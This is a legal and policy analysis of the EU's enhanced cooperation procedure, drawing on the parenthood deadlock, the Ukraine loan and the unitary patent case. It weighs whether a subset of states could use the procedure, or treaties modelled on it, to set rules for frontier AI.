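# Enhanced cooperation as a model for frontier AI rules made by some states or developers without the rest

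## Blocked agreement and the idea of going ahead as a group

Enhanced cooperation is a European Union procedure that lets nine or more of the 27 member states make EU law for themselves when the Union as a whole cannot agree. On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice ministers recorded that they could not agree unanimously on rules for recognising parenthood across borders, and under the EU treaties that finding allows the procedure to be used again, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026).

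Governments that want common rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar refusal. Many of them are willing to agree, but the United States, home to several of the leading developers, is not. The EU has had a procedure for this kind of deadlock since the Treaty of Amsterdam in the late 1990s, with a minimum number of states, conditions they must meet and a court to enforce them. It is much less clear how much of that procedure would work outside the EU.

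The draft EU regulation on parenthood is a good example of a blocked proposal. If one member state registers a couple as a child's parents and the family moves, the next state may recognise only one of them. EU law already requires every member state to accept the family tie for rights that EU law itself grants, such as free movement, but not for inheritance or consent to the child's medical treatment. In December 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation to close this gap, which it estimated could affect about 2 million children.

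Cross-border family law needs a unanimous vote in the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, and the draft never got one. NewsIreland.EU's *Ireland leads majority on parenthood rights* (2026) names Hungary, Romania and Poland among the governments that blocked the draft, and attributes their refusal to the parental rights of same-sex couples. Ziegler's *Surrogacy divides EU* (2026) relays a report whose headline blames surrogacy instead. On either account the governments disagree on principle, which may be why almost four years of redrafting did not settle the dispute. Ireland, then chairing the Council, negotiated a compromise text and stopped waiting for the holdouts. An unnamed senior diplomat told NewsIreland.EU that well over nine states want to proceed. However, they had not yet sent the Commission a formal request, so the headline about nine states and their own pact was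 premature. According to the official announcement, the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026), ministers had taken only a "first step towards possible cooperation".

### Unanimity, qualified majority and consensus

A single state cannot block most EU law. The Council does about 80% of its legislative work by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*, unanimity is required for a limited set of subjects that governments regard as sensitive, including foreign policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and parts of justice policy. Every state has a veto on these subjects, whatever its size.

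The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that a minority blocking a qualified majority must include at least four states, even if three large ones together hold more than 35% of the population. If that rule had governed family law, Hungary, Romania and Poland could not have blocked the parenthood draft by themselves. An abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority but does not block a proposal under unanimity, where a government that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can abstain.

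International conferences usually work by consensus, without counting votes. The chair proposes a text and declares it adopted if no delegation objects. In practice this is close to unanimity in the Council, since in both cases one open objection blocks a text but silence does not.

A veto weakens an agreement well before anyone uses it. Suppose four governments want outside experts to test AI models before release, but a fifth will accept only a rule that companies describe their own tests. If all five must agree, the four have to choose between the fifth's rule and no agreement. The fifth can get its way without arguing well or offering anything in return, as long as it minds failure less than the others do. Agreements reached this way tend to require little more than what the least willing government would have done anyway.

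### What frontier AI rules might require

Demands for frontier AI rules range from mild to severe. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September 2026, falls roughly in the middle. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Neither the United States nor China did. The signatories want mandatory testing of models before deployment, and they want companies to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

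Testing before release means a developer or an outside body checks a finished model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as helping with cyberattacks or evading its operators' controls, before customers can use it. Incident reporting comes later, when a model does something harmful or unexpected and its developer tells a regulator. The regulator then tells others, so that another company does not have to discover the same fault itself.

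The call does not include two stricter kinds of rule, shutdown requirements and limits on training. A shutdown requirement would oblige developers to keep a tested means of stopping a model, cutting its access to other systems and withdrawing it from use. This is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but close to impossible for one whose files anyone can download. Limits on training would apply earlier, when a developer builds the model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. A rule might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid a more capable model until the developer has shown that it can control the previous one.

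Public figures have come close to this second idea without putting it in legal form. Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow model development because safety work was falling behind. His concrete proposals, which were softer than this appeal, were permanent independent evaluators inside the big companies, shared safety standards, and international cooperation. Von der Leyen also addressed the pace of development a few days later, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

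Some rules depend on full participation much more than others. Ten governments that exchange incident reports learn from each other even if an eleventh doesn't share its own. But if the ten cap training while the eleventh hosts an unrestrained competitor, they may achieve little beyond changing who leads.

### Four answers to a block

Governments that meet a refusal can wait and keep talking. The EU has done this for more than a decade with its plan to join up national capital markets, which vested interests in various countries have held back, according to Zawya's *EU weighs two-track approach to break economic reform deadlock*. It has so far done the same with a worldwide AI agreement, which its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has pledged to keep seeking despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Waiting sometimes works, because governments change.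 But AI rules go out of date faster than family law. The Commission proposed its parenthood draft the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a text of that kind can still be usable after four years. An AI rule drafted that month would have been written with the first version of ChatGPT in mind.

When one party blocks an agreement, the others can weaken the text until the objector accepts it. This is common in diplomacy, but it can fail. The final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 did little more than acknowledge a need for cooperation on AI governance. *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, observed that even this was too much for the United States. The other participants had compromised on the text without getting US agreement.

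A bolder option is to change the voting rule. The EU treaties contain "passerelle" clauses, which allow a subject to move from unanimity to majority voting without a full treaty revision. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists one for cross-border family law. But the Council must decide unanimously to use the clause, and a government that would veto the parenthood rules has good reason to block a change that would remove its veto. States negotiating about AI outside the EU lack even this option, because there is no world legislature whose voting rule they could amend.

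The remaining option is to proceed as a smaller group. In February 2026 von der Leyen wrote to EU leaders that they should always aim for agreement among all 27 member states but be ready to use enhanced cooperation where a lack of progress threatened Europe's competitiveness or capacity to act. Euronews' *As challenges mount, a two-speed Europe emerges as a way out* (2026) found the suggestion striking coming from a Commission president.

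The last of these answers changes how likely the others are to work. Richard Corbett, a former member of the European Parliament, gives the best example in *What can be done if a single government seeks to paralyse the EU?* (2026). In 1985 Denmark, Greece and the United Kingdom opposed a conference to revise the treaties. The other governments outvoted them and convened it, amid open talk of building a new union without the reluctant states. Persuasion had failed, but the credible threat of being left out brought all three into the negotiations, and the resulting Single European Act extended majority voting. However, those governments already belonged to the European Community and had a great deal to lose by being marginalised within it. The United States may not feel the same about an AI agreement among others.

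### Opt-outs, separate treaties and coalitions of the willing

Several arrangements resemble enhanced cooperation from a distance, and politicians do not always keep them apart.

With an opt-out, the member states agree on a treaty or policy for the whole Union, and one of them obtains an exemption, as Denmark did from EU justice policy. Under enhanced cooperation, there is no Union-wide rule to be exempt from. A group of states adopts its own acts, which bind only the states that take part, the participants. A state usually wins an opt-out by threatening to block something the others want. Enhanced cooperation allows the others to refuse the exemption and go ahead without that state.

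States may also sign an ordinary treaty among themselves, outside the EU framework. Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands did so at Schengen in 1985, when they agreed to phase out checks at their shared borders. Corbett also cites the 2012 "Fiscal Compact" on budget discipline, which all but two member states signed to get round a British veto. As long as such a treaty does not contradict EU law, it needs no permission from the EU's institutions, and it does not need the minimum of nine states that enhanced cooperation requires.

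Enhanced cooperation was partly meant to make separate treaties like Schengen unnecessary. Eric Philippart, a single-market expert at the Commission, argues in *Defragmenting the Single Market through 'Enhanced Cooperation'* that governments wanted to stop EU-related policies from developing outside the EU. By his account, the signatories of a separate treaty still have to decide by unanimity and have no budget of their own, enforcement is doubtful, and a change of government in one capital can stall the whole arrangement. Enhanced cooperation instead uses the EU's existing institutions, including its Court of Justice. Philippart works for the Commission, which must propose any enhanced cooperation before it can start, so he may be inclined to favour it. Schengen also grew to cover most of the continent, which counts against the view that separate treaties wither. His point about enforcement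 is harder to dismiss, because an AI coalition would have no Court of Justice to rely on.

The informal "coalition of the willing" is the loosest arrangement of all. The one that supports Ukraine includes Britain, which is no longer a member of the EU, and in November 2026 five of the coalition's countries joined the EU institutions in a team for peace talks, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Such a coalition can form quickly with any membership it likes, but it makes no law, and governments can stop taking part whenever they want. The phrase has become ambiguous because, as Philippart notes, the French and German leaders have also used it when calling for faster progress on EU single-market laws, where the tool under discussion was formal enhanced cooperation. For AI, the distinction between the two arrangements matters more than the label. The September call on frontier models is a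 coalition of the willing in the loose sense, because its signatories have stated what they want without binding themselves to anything.

### Carrying the idea over to AI

No author appears to have proposed enhanced cooperation by name as a model for frontier AI rules. Even people who want the EU to use the procedure more do not mention AI. Philippart, for example, suggests using it for company law, capital markets, corporate tax, professional qualifications and cross-border business contracts. The closest proposal is *Building CERN for AI*, a plan by the think tank CFG for a joint research laboratory that would start with European states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and admit others in tiers. Its membership looks much like a group going ahead without the rest, but the laboratory would build AI rather than restrain it, and its suggested legal basis is a different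 treaty article, on joint research undertakings.

AI rules seldom face a national veto inside the EU, because its main AI law, the AI Act, needed only a qualified majority. The refusals that matter come from outside the EU, where its enhanced cooperation procedure has no force. The existing coalition could not use the procedure either. Of the 20 countries behind the September call, eight are EU member states, one fewer than the procedure requires, and the other twelve could not take part. The procedure's design might still work elsewhere, depending on when a group may go ahead, who may join later, and what the group can do about those who stay out.

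The Council may let a group of member states proceed only after finding that the Union as a whole cannot reach the objective within a reasonable period. States outside the EU need no such permission to sign a treaty with one another, so any similar condition would be voluntary. It might still be worth adopting if it persuaded doubters that the group had tried to include them. EU law also lets any member state join later if it accepts the conditions. Late entry could be harder to allow in an AI agreement, because members might be sharing test results or model access that they would hesitate to give a rival.

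The hardest problem is the states and developers that do not join. Parenthood rules agreed by a dozen states would work for a child who moves from Ireland to Portugal, whether or not Hungary ever signs. But a frontier model does not stay where it was trained, so an outsider's model may harm people in states that followed every rule they had agreed on.

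## How enhanced cooperation works and which subjects it covers

Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU, 2020) sets the main conditions for enhanced cooperation, and Articles 326 to 334 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU, 2020) fill in the detail. A group of states needs two separate legal acts. The Council first gives permission in an authorising decision, on which all 27 member states vote. The participants then make the law itself in an implementing act, on which only they vote. A state that stays out can therefore help to permit or block a law that would not bind it.

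### From request to law

The group, which must have at least nine member states, first sends the Commission a request setting out the scope and objectives of its plan. The Commission can turn this request into a proposal to the Council or decline, in which case it only has to give the group its reasons. The European Parliament then votes on the proposal, and can give or withhold its consent but cannot amend the text. Finally, the Council must find that the Union as a whole cannot reach the objective within a reasonable period (the last-resort condition), and on most subjects it authorises the cooperation by qualified majority.

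The group then legislates by whatever procedure the treaties prescribe for the subject. Parliament takes part as a whole, including members elected in states that stayed out. The only difference is in the Council, where ministers from all 27 states may attend and argue, but Article 330 lets only participants vote. Where the subject requires unanimity, only the participants have to agree. Where a qualified majority is enough, the usual percentages apply to the group alone, so a law needs the votes of 55% of the participants, representing 65% of their combined population. In a group of nine, five populous states could outvote the other four.

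*The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation* (Böttner, 2022), a legal study of the procedure, explains the purpose of the right to attend. States that stay out can raise their concerns while the text can still be changed, which may make it easier for them to join later and discourages the group from diverging from the rest of the Union.

If a subject requires unanimity, Article 333 lets the participants end their own vetoes by switching to qualified majority voting, unless the decision has military or defence implications. All participants must agree to the switch. Governments outside the group cannot block it, whereas they could block a switch under a general passerelle clause.

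The remaining articles limit what the group may do and settle its relations with everyone else.

| Article (TFEU) | Rule |
|---|---|
| 326 | The cooperation must comply with the treaties and existing EU law. It must not undermine the internal market or economic, social and territorial cohesion. It must not hinder trade between member states, discriminate in that trade or distort competition between them. |
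| 327 | Participants must respect the powers, rights and obligations of non-participants, who in turn must not obstruct the participants. |
| 328 | Any member state may join at the start or later, if it meets the conditions in the authorising decision and accepts the acts already in force. The Commission and the participants must encourage others to join. |
| 331 | A state that wants to join later notifies the Council and the Commission, which has four months to confirm its participation or explain what is missing. After a second refusal the state can turn to the Council. |
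| 332 | Participants pay for the cooperation, apart from the EU institutions' administrative costs, unless all 27 states agree otherwise. |
| 334 | The Council and the Commission must keep the cooperation consistent with other EU policies. |

Under Article 20 TEU, countries that later join the EU do not have to accept acts adopted through enhanced cooperation, although they must accept the rest of EU law.

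If governments deadlock over certain draft criminal-justice measures, nine states can notify the EU institutions and proceed without an authorising vote, because the treaties treat authorisation as given. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, was set up this way in 2017.

### How the rules loosened

The first version of the procedure was much harder to use. Under the Treaty of Amsterdam, according to EUR-Lex's *Closer cooperation*, a group had to include a majority of the member states, and any government could veto the authorising vote by citing important reasons of national policy. Governments had never used the procedure when they revised it in the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001. According to EUR-Lex's *Enhanced cooperation*, Nice fixed the minimum at eight states however large the Union became, removed this veto except in foreign policy,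 and added the condition that cooperation must not undermine the internal market. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, raised the minimum to nine and made Parliament's consent a general requirement outside foreign policy. The first group obtained authorisation in 2010 for rules on which country's law governs a cross-border divorce.

### The loan to Ukraine

The most recent completed case shows how fast the procedure can move when most governments want it to. In late 2025 Ukraine was running out of money and needed EU funds by the second quarter of 2026. On 3 December the Commission proposed a package of laws built around a "reparations loan", which would have drawn on Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Belgium, where most of those assets are held, feared the legal and financial consequences. It demanded that the other member states share the risk in full and without a cap,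 according to *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026).

On 18 December the EU's leaders agreed instead that the Union would borrow up to €90 billion on the capital markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, with Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia carrying none of the cost. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) records that the member states' ambassadors acknowledged the deadlock on 19 December, and that the other 24 states sent their request on 20 December. The Commission responded with a proposal three days later.

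Parliament consented on 21 January 2026 by 499 votes to 135, with 24 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs approve "enhanced cooperation" for €90 billion EU support loan to Ukraine* (2026). The Council authorised the group on 29 January. Parliament approved the implementing act on 11 February and the Council did so on 24 February, the date on EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/467 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The procedure took 66 days from the states' request to the finished law.

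This speed depended on an earlier deal. The leaders agreed to use enhanced cooperation the day before the ambassadors recorded the deadlock, so the ambassadors' finding mostly confirmed that deal. The states that stayed out had little reason to resist, because the deal protected them from the cost. Only Hungary was expected to abstain from the authorising vote, according to a preparatory note of 27 January that has the same title as the decision, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026). Czechia and Slovakia were evidently ready to vote for a loan that they would not help to guarantee. Hungary's abstention counted as a vote against and did not change the result.

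In its authorising decision, the Council addresses each treaty condition in turn, some more carefully than others. It explains at length how helping Ukraine serves the Union's objectives, but on the internal market it only asserts, in two sentences, that the cooperation will respect Article 326. That is probably enough for a loan to a country outside the Union, since lending to Ukraine does not stop a Slovak firm from selling in Germany. Böttner had already found in earlier cases that the institutions ask for little proof that a cooperation will strengthen European integration. They mostly compare it with having no common law at all, a test almost any law would pass.

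Article 332 required the 24 participants to pay the interest and other borrowing costs of the loan to Ukraine. These costs go through the EU's common budget, to which all 27 states contribute, so the non-participants receive a refund of their share. The budget commissioner estimated the costs at about €1 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year from 2028, according to Peters and colleagues. A state that joins late must take on its share of the guarantee for the whole loan, including money the EU lent before it joined, so waiting to see whether Ukraine repays would not free it from the earlier risk.

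Peters and colleagues count the loan as only the fifth successful use of enhanced cooperation. In all the earlier cases the law itself needed unanimity, but the loan regulation needed only a qualified majority because it rests on Article 212 TFEU, which covers financial help to countries outside the EU. The 24 could have outvoted the other three and made them pay. They used enhanced cooperation because another part of the plan required all 27 votes and the three would vote for it only if they were exempted from the loan, which makes the arrangement close to an opt-out.

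### The budget change that still needed everyone

The other part of the plan was a change to the EU's long-term budget. To assure lenders that the EU could repay them even if Ukraine did not, the 24 planned to back the loan with the budget's "headroom", the gap between the most that the EU may collect from its members and what it plans to spend. The existing budget regulation did not allow this for the new loan. The European Parliament's *Amending the multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027* describes the amendment, which lets the EU guarantee up to €90 billion above its normal spending ceilings. Under Article 312 TFEU, such an amendment needs a unanimous Council. Because the budget belongs to all 27 states, the 24 could not use enhanced cooperation to amend it without the consent of the three that stayed out.

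Hungary agreed to the plan in December but went back on it in February. On 24 February ministers adopted the loan regulation but not the budget change, so the 24 participating states had a valid law but could not pay out under it. Vysotska and Protz (2026), in *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*, attribute the failure to adopt the budget change to Hungary's refusal. Peters and colleagues say that Slovakia blocked it too. Both governments were complaining about Russian oil, not the loan. The oil had stopped reaching them in January after damage to the Druzhba pipeline in Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russian drones, while Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Ukraine of deliberately delaying the repairs.

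The block lasted two months. The oil began to flow again on 23 April, and the Council completed the budget change the same day. Hungary and Slovakia signed only after the oil had arrived, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU approves €90bn loan for Ukraine and adopts 20th sanctions package* (2026). Orbán had also lost the Hungarian election on 12 April. PBS's *EU approves a $106B loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports both events, and their effects are hard to separate. The timing suggests that the oil was the condition for signing, and that the election had removed Orbán's campaign motive for continuing the quarrel. Either way, the treaty procedure did nothing to end the block. Ukraine received the first €3.2 billion of the loan in June, according to Euronews' *Ukraine gets €3.2 billion from EU support loan, von der Leyen says* (2026).

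The participants might have avoided this by guaranteeing the money themselves, which would have needed no vote from Hungary. The Commission's package of 3 December had included a guarantee by willing states as a fallback for the reparations loan, in case the budget change failed. The 24 chose to use the common budget instead, which exposed them to a veto. That experience hasn't ended the use of partial membership for such loans. By late November several prime ministers wanted to stay out of a €45 billion EU loan for Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026).

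### Powers a group can and cannot borrow

A group acting under Article 20 can use only the powers that the member states have already given the EU. Nine states therefore cannot use enhanced cooperation to give the EU power over a new subject. They need either a treaty change, which requires all 27, or an ordinary international agreement. Böttner regards this limit as a safeguard against a "second Union" forming inside the first.

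The group may use an EU power only if it is non-exclusive. In areas of exclusive competence, only the Union may make binding law, unless it authorises the member states to act. Article 3 TFEU lists these areas as the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro states, the conservation of fish stocks, and trade policy towards the rest of the world. These powers are exclusive so that the Union acts as one. A customs union, for example, needs a single customs tariff.

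Most other subjects, including the internal market, consumer protection, energy and cross-border justice, fall under shared competence. Member states may legislate on them to the extent that the EU has not. The decision authorising the loan also addressed this distinction, by noting that Article 3 does not mention financial help to other countries.

The group must also describe its plans in some detail. Böttner argues that the Council cannot authorise cooperation across a whole policy area, because nobody could then judge whether the Union was unable to act or what the effects would be. Nine governments therefore could not obtain general permission to regulate frontier AI. They would need a draft on a particular matter, such as testing before release, and might have to request a wider authorisation when the technology developed beyond the scope of the first.

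### Whether nine states could go beyond the AI Act

The EU's AI Act rests on two treaty articles. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, is the basis for the Act's limits on police use of biometric identification. The rules for general-purpose AI models rest on Article 114, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that products can circulate freely. Both articles require only a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government can veto an amendment to the Act.

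The usual reason for enhanced cooperation is therefore missing. Böttner sees no legal bar to using it where majority voting applies, and the Ukraine loan has since confirmed this. But the votes are much harder to get. Suppose nine states want developers to obtain a licence before they release a frontier model, and their proposal fails because only those nine support it. To go ahead alone, they need an authorising decision, which requires the votes of at least 15 states representing 65% of the EU's population. At least six governments that did not want the law would have to vote to let the nine adopt it. The same 15 votes, representing the same share of the population, would have passed the law for the whole Union.

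When a subject requires unanimity and one government blocks 24 others, those 24 already have far more votes than they need to authorise enhanced cooperation. But nine states that wanted joint AI rules would need votes from non-participants, whose support would depend on who bears the burden. A government might be willing to let its neighbours impose licences on their own developers, hoping to attract those developers itself. It would be much less willing to authorise a rule that kept its own companies' models off nine national markets.

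The nine states' next obstacle would be the AI Act, which sets the same obligations across the EU for companies that put general-purpose models on the market. If a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Only the Commission enforces these obligations. A licensing authority run by the nine states would add a condition that the Act does not contain, so a developer that fully complied with the Act could offer its model in 18 member states but not in the other nine.

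Article 326 seems to rule this out, since it forbids barriers to trade between member states and requires compliance with existing EU law. Böttner concludes that the law of the whole Union prevails over a group's law where the two conflict. The nine could reply that, on Böttner's account, the compliance requirement is partly meant to stop a group from undoing what the Union has already achieved, and that a stricter safety rule does not lower anyone's protection. They might add that a model dangerous enough to need a licence is not an ordinary product.

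This reply is probably too weak. The AI Act is meant to protect people, but also to give developers one set of rules for one market, and a second set would defeat that purpose even if it were safer. The Act expressly allows member states to adopt laws that are more favourable to workers but has no similar general clause for stricter rules on frontier models, which suggests that its drafters did not mean to allow them. No court has decided the question, and a court might uphold a narrow measure but reject a full licensing system. A government that wanted certainty would do better to seek a majority for amending the Act.

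Article 114 lets a state introduce a stricter national rule after the EU has harmonised a subject, but only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the natural or working environment and a problem specific to that state. Frontier AI would rarely meet these conditions. The danger that a model will help someone attack a power grid, for example, is much the same across the EU.

States may have more room to make rules for the period before a model reaches the market, because the AI Act largely leaves out research, testing and development at that stage. A developer must, however, notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold. Nine states could argue that a limit on training runs inside their borders fills a gap in the Act without contradicting it. They would still need a treaty article that gives the Union power to impose such a limit. Article 114 would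 be an awkward choice, because a limit that applies in only a third of the member states does little to unify the market. Article 352 TFEU lets the Union act where the treaties set an objective but provide no specific power, and it requires unanimity. Böttner thinks that a group can use it, though other lawyers doubt this. That doubt was one reason governments did not try enhanced cooperation for a plan on charitable foundations that lacked unanimous support.

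Even a lawful cap might achieve little, because it would restrain only developers who train in the nine participating states, and they could move their training runs to one of the other 18 member states. Developers who already train in those 18 states or in the United States could continue. Companies in the participating states could also complain that the cap distorted competition.

Criminal law offers a narrower route. The treaties let the EU define computer crime, one of the areas in which a deadlock can trigger the automatic authorisation. If a directive on the deliberate use of AI models for cyberattacks stalled because one government invoked the safeguard for its criminal-justice system, nine others could proceed without a Council vote to permit it. Such a law would punish misuse but do little about a developer who carelessly released an unsafe model.

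### Export controls and foreign policy

Export controls are among the most direct ways to influence AI development abroad, because training frontier models requires specialised chips, and making those chips requires machines that few companies can build. Nine member states cannot use enhanced cooperation to adopt such controls in the Union's name without the rest, because Article 207 TFEU places export policy within the common commercial policy, which is an exclusive competence of the Union.

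The states can still act through national law. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, allows each government to add items to a national control list for reasons of public security. In 2023 the Netherlands used its national powers to require export licences for some advanced chip-making machines. Nine governments could each adopt the same list on the same day. The result might closely resemble enhanced cooperation, but it would be nine separate national measures, and each government could repeal its own without a common vote.

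The EU's common foreign and security policy is open to enhanced cooperation, but Article 329 requires the Council to authorise it unanimously. The states that want to cooperate send their request to the Council rather than the Commission. The EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission give opinions on whether the plan fits with the Union's other policies, and Parliament only receives a copy. The Treaty of Amsterdam had excluded foreign policy from enhanced cooperation. The Treaty of Nice allowed it for carrying out positions the EU had already agreed, but not for military matters.

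The treaties do not explain why the veto survived in foreign policy. It probably did because foreign policy is hard to confine to the states that want it. An Irish divorce rule does not affect a Hungarian family, but if nine states used the EU's institutions to demand a worldwide halt to certain training runs, the United States might well treat the demand as the EU's position and retaliate through trade, where the other 18 could not separate themselves from the nine. Governments outside the group therefore have an interest in what it does. Unanimity lets them protect that interest, but it also brings back the deadlock that enhanced cooperation was supposed to break.

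How a group classifies its plan affects which rules apply. About €60 billion of the Ukraine loan is for defence production, which sounds like security policy. But the regulation rests on Article 212 and so counts as economic cooperation with another country, which meant a qualified majority was enough to authorise it. Peters and colleagues report that legal experts accepted this classification, which also avoided a treaty rule against paying for military operations from the EU budget. A group could plausibly use the same article to help Ukraine set up an AI testing centre, but it would be harder to present negotiations with China over limits on frontier training as technical assistance.

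### What is left for AI

Enhanced cooperation best suits AI projects in which participants fund something without banning anything. Nine states could fund a joint institute to test frontier models, or shared computing power for safety research. Neither would keep a product off any market. EU action on research also leaves member states free to act themselves. Enhanced cooperation would give such an institute EU staff, EU budget rules and access to the Court of Justice. But the same governments could also found it by a separate treaty, and the 24 lenders' experience with the budget is a reason to consider that first. A treaty would not release them from the AI Act, so it would not remove the obstacles to a licensing system.

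An ordinary agreement could also include Britain or Canada as full members, which is not possible under enhanced cooperation. Countries outside the Union can at most attach themselves to it. The Council added a clause to the Ukraine loan that lets countries such as the United Kingdom take part in its defence purchases if they contribute to the borrowing costs, but these countries have no vote on the law. Böttner notes that a group of participating member states can, under certain conditions, use the Union's external powers to make agreements with other countries.

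A worldwide coalition would not have the EU's institutions, but it could easily copy some of the rules of enhanced cooperation into a treaty. Outsiders could attend and speak without voting, members could bear the costs, and a group could agree unanimously to take its later decisions by majority. Copying the authorising decision makes less sense. In the EU, that decision gives non-participants a say in whether the group may use institutions that belong to all member states, but states that build their own institutions would not need such permission.

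The Ukraine loan also shows how outsiders could hold up such a coalition. The 24 participating states had the votes, the money and a valid law, but they still waited two months because one component needed the agreement of all 27. Governments that want to test American models before release would need the developers to give them access, and the developers might need Washington's permission. A treaty among willing states can set out what the tests should cover, but whoever controls access to the models can still block the tests from outside the coalition.

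## The last-resort condition

Under Article 20(2) TEU, the Council may authorise enhanced cooperation only "as a last resort", once it has established that the Union as a whole cannot attain the objectives of the cooperation within a reasonable period. Without this condition, a majority could proceed without a reluctant government as soon as a disagreement arose.

The treaty does not define the objective, the reasonable period or the form of the Council's finding. The states choose the objective in their request, and their choice can decide the outcome. For example, all 27 governments could probably agree to recognise some parents across borders, but not all those the parenthood draft covers.

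The treaty also does not define a reasonable period in months. The Court of Justice has since read the condition to mean that there must be no prospect of a law for the whole Union. Years of failed talks are evidence of this, but a group does not have to wait for a set time.

Ministers usually record a deadlock some time before the Council finds that the last-resort condition is met. For the EU's unitary patent, the only case in which governments have fought over this condition in court, the gap was four months. On parenthood, the Council of the EU has announced that ministers have recorded a deadlock, but it has not yet made the finding, which would have to come in an authorising decision.

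### Spain and Italy against the unitary patent

An inventor can apply to the European Patent Office for a "European patent" under a 1973 convention, but it works like a bundle of national patents, with the extent of protection set by each country's law. In July 2000 the Commission proposed a single patent with the same effect throughout the Union. The treaty requires unanimity on the languages of such a patent, and the talks failed on that point. On 30 June 2010 the Commission proposed that the office grant the patent in English, French or German. Spain and Italy refused a system that left out their languages.

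Twelve states asked for enhanced cooperation in December 2010 and thirteen more soon joined them. The Council authorised the group of 25 on 10 March 2011, and Spain and Italy sued in May. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber), 16 April 2013* (2013) rejected all their arguments, including claims that the Council had misused its powers and that the talks were unfinished.

The two governments argued that the Council had misused its powers because its real aim was to remove them from a difficult negotiation and so take away their veto over languages. They said the procedure exists for cases in which some states are not yet ready to join a common project, whereas they objected to the language rules. They cited the Council's speed as evidence.

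A claim of misuse of powers is hard to win. The Court annuls a measure on this ground only if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that an institution acted solely or chiefly for an improper purpose, or to evade a procedure that the treaty prescribes for the situation. It found no such evidence here. The treaties do not bar enhanced cooperation on subjects that require unanimity, and Article 333 implies that groups will use it there. The Court added that the Union may be unable to act for various reasons. It is enough that some governments have no interest in a common law, or that all of them want one but fail to agree on its content.

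Spain also argued that the plan was really a special agreement under the 1973 convention, which lets a group of its members create a patent with unitary effect. The Court accepted that the 25 states could have made such an agreement, but held that having this option did not make enhanced cooperation improper. "Last resort" therefore refers to lawmaking by the whole Union, and a group does not have to try an ordinary treaty first.

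Spain argued that the talks were unfinished, pointing out that less than six months had passed between the Commission's language proposal and its proposal for enhanced cooperation. It said the earlier years should not count because governments had settled a common approach in 2003 and had not discussed languages in substance afterwards. Italy conceded that the Council has broad discretion, but said the talks on languages had been brief and the Council's reasons were inadequate.

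The Court described the condition as "particularly important". It reasoned that the search for a compromise among all member states would suffer if every fruitless negotiation could lead to enhanced cooperation. The condition is therefore met only when the Union cannot adopt the law in the foreseeable future. But the Court left that judgement largely to the Council, which is best placed to know whether governments are willing to compromise. Judges check only that the Council examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially and gave adequate reasons.

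The Council passed this test easily. The Court let it count the talks held since 2000, in which governments had discussed a considerable number of language schemes without finding enough support for any of them. Spain and Italy produced no specific evidence that any scheme could still succeed. The Council gave only short reasons, but the Court accepted them because both countries had taken part in the talks and knew what had happened.

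It is hard to see what evidence the dissenting governments could have produced. To show that a compromise was within reach, a dissenting government needs other governments to confirm it, and all 25 of the others had asked to go ahead with enhanced cooperation.

Szwarc (2013), in *Comment on Kingdom of Spain v. Council Italian Republic v. Council*, called the Court's control over enhanced cooperation "illusory" so far. Authorising decisions had consisted of two short articles naming the states and the subject, which left judges little to examine except the Council's own preamble. The disputed language rules appeared only in that preamble, and the Court declined to review them because they were still at a preparatory stage. Spain had to bring new cases against the regulations that followed, and lost them in 2015. Szwarc understood why judges avoid what is really a political choice, but warned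 that their restraint could be dangerous for the states left outside. The criticism seems fair, although even light review forces the Council to set out a history of the talks that its opponents can attack, which a coalition of states outside the EU would not have to do.

### How long governments waited

| Plan | Commission's proposal | Governments record the deadlock | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
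| Unitary patent | July 2000 | November 2010 | Ten years |
| Financial transaction tax | September 2011 | Summer 2012 | Less than a year |
| Parenthood | December 2022 | 4 December 2026 | Almost four years |
| Loan to Ukraine | 3 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 16 days |

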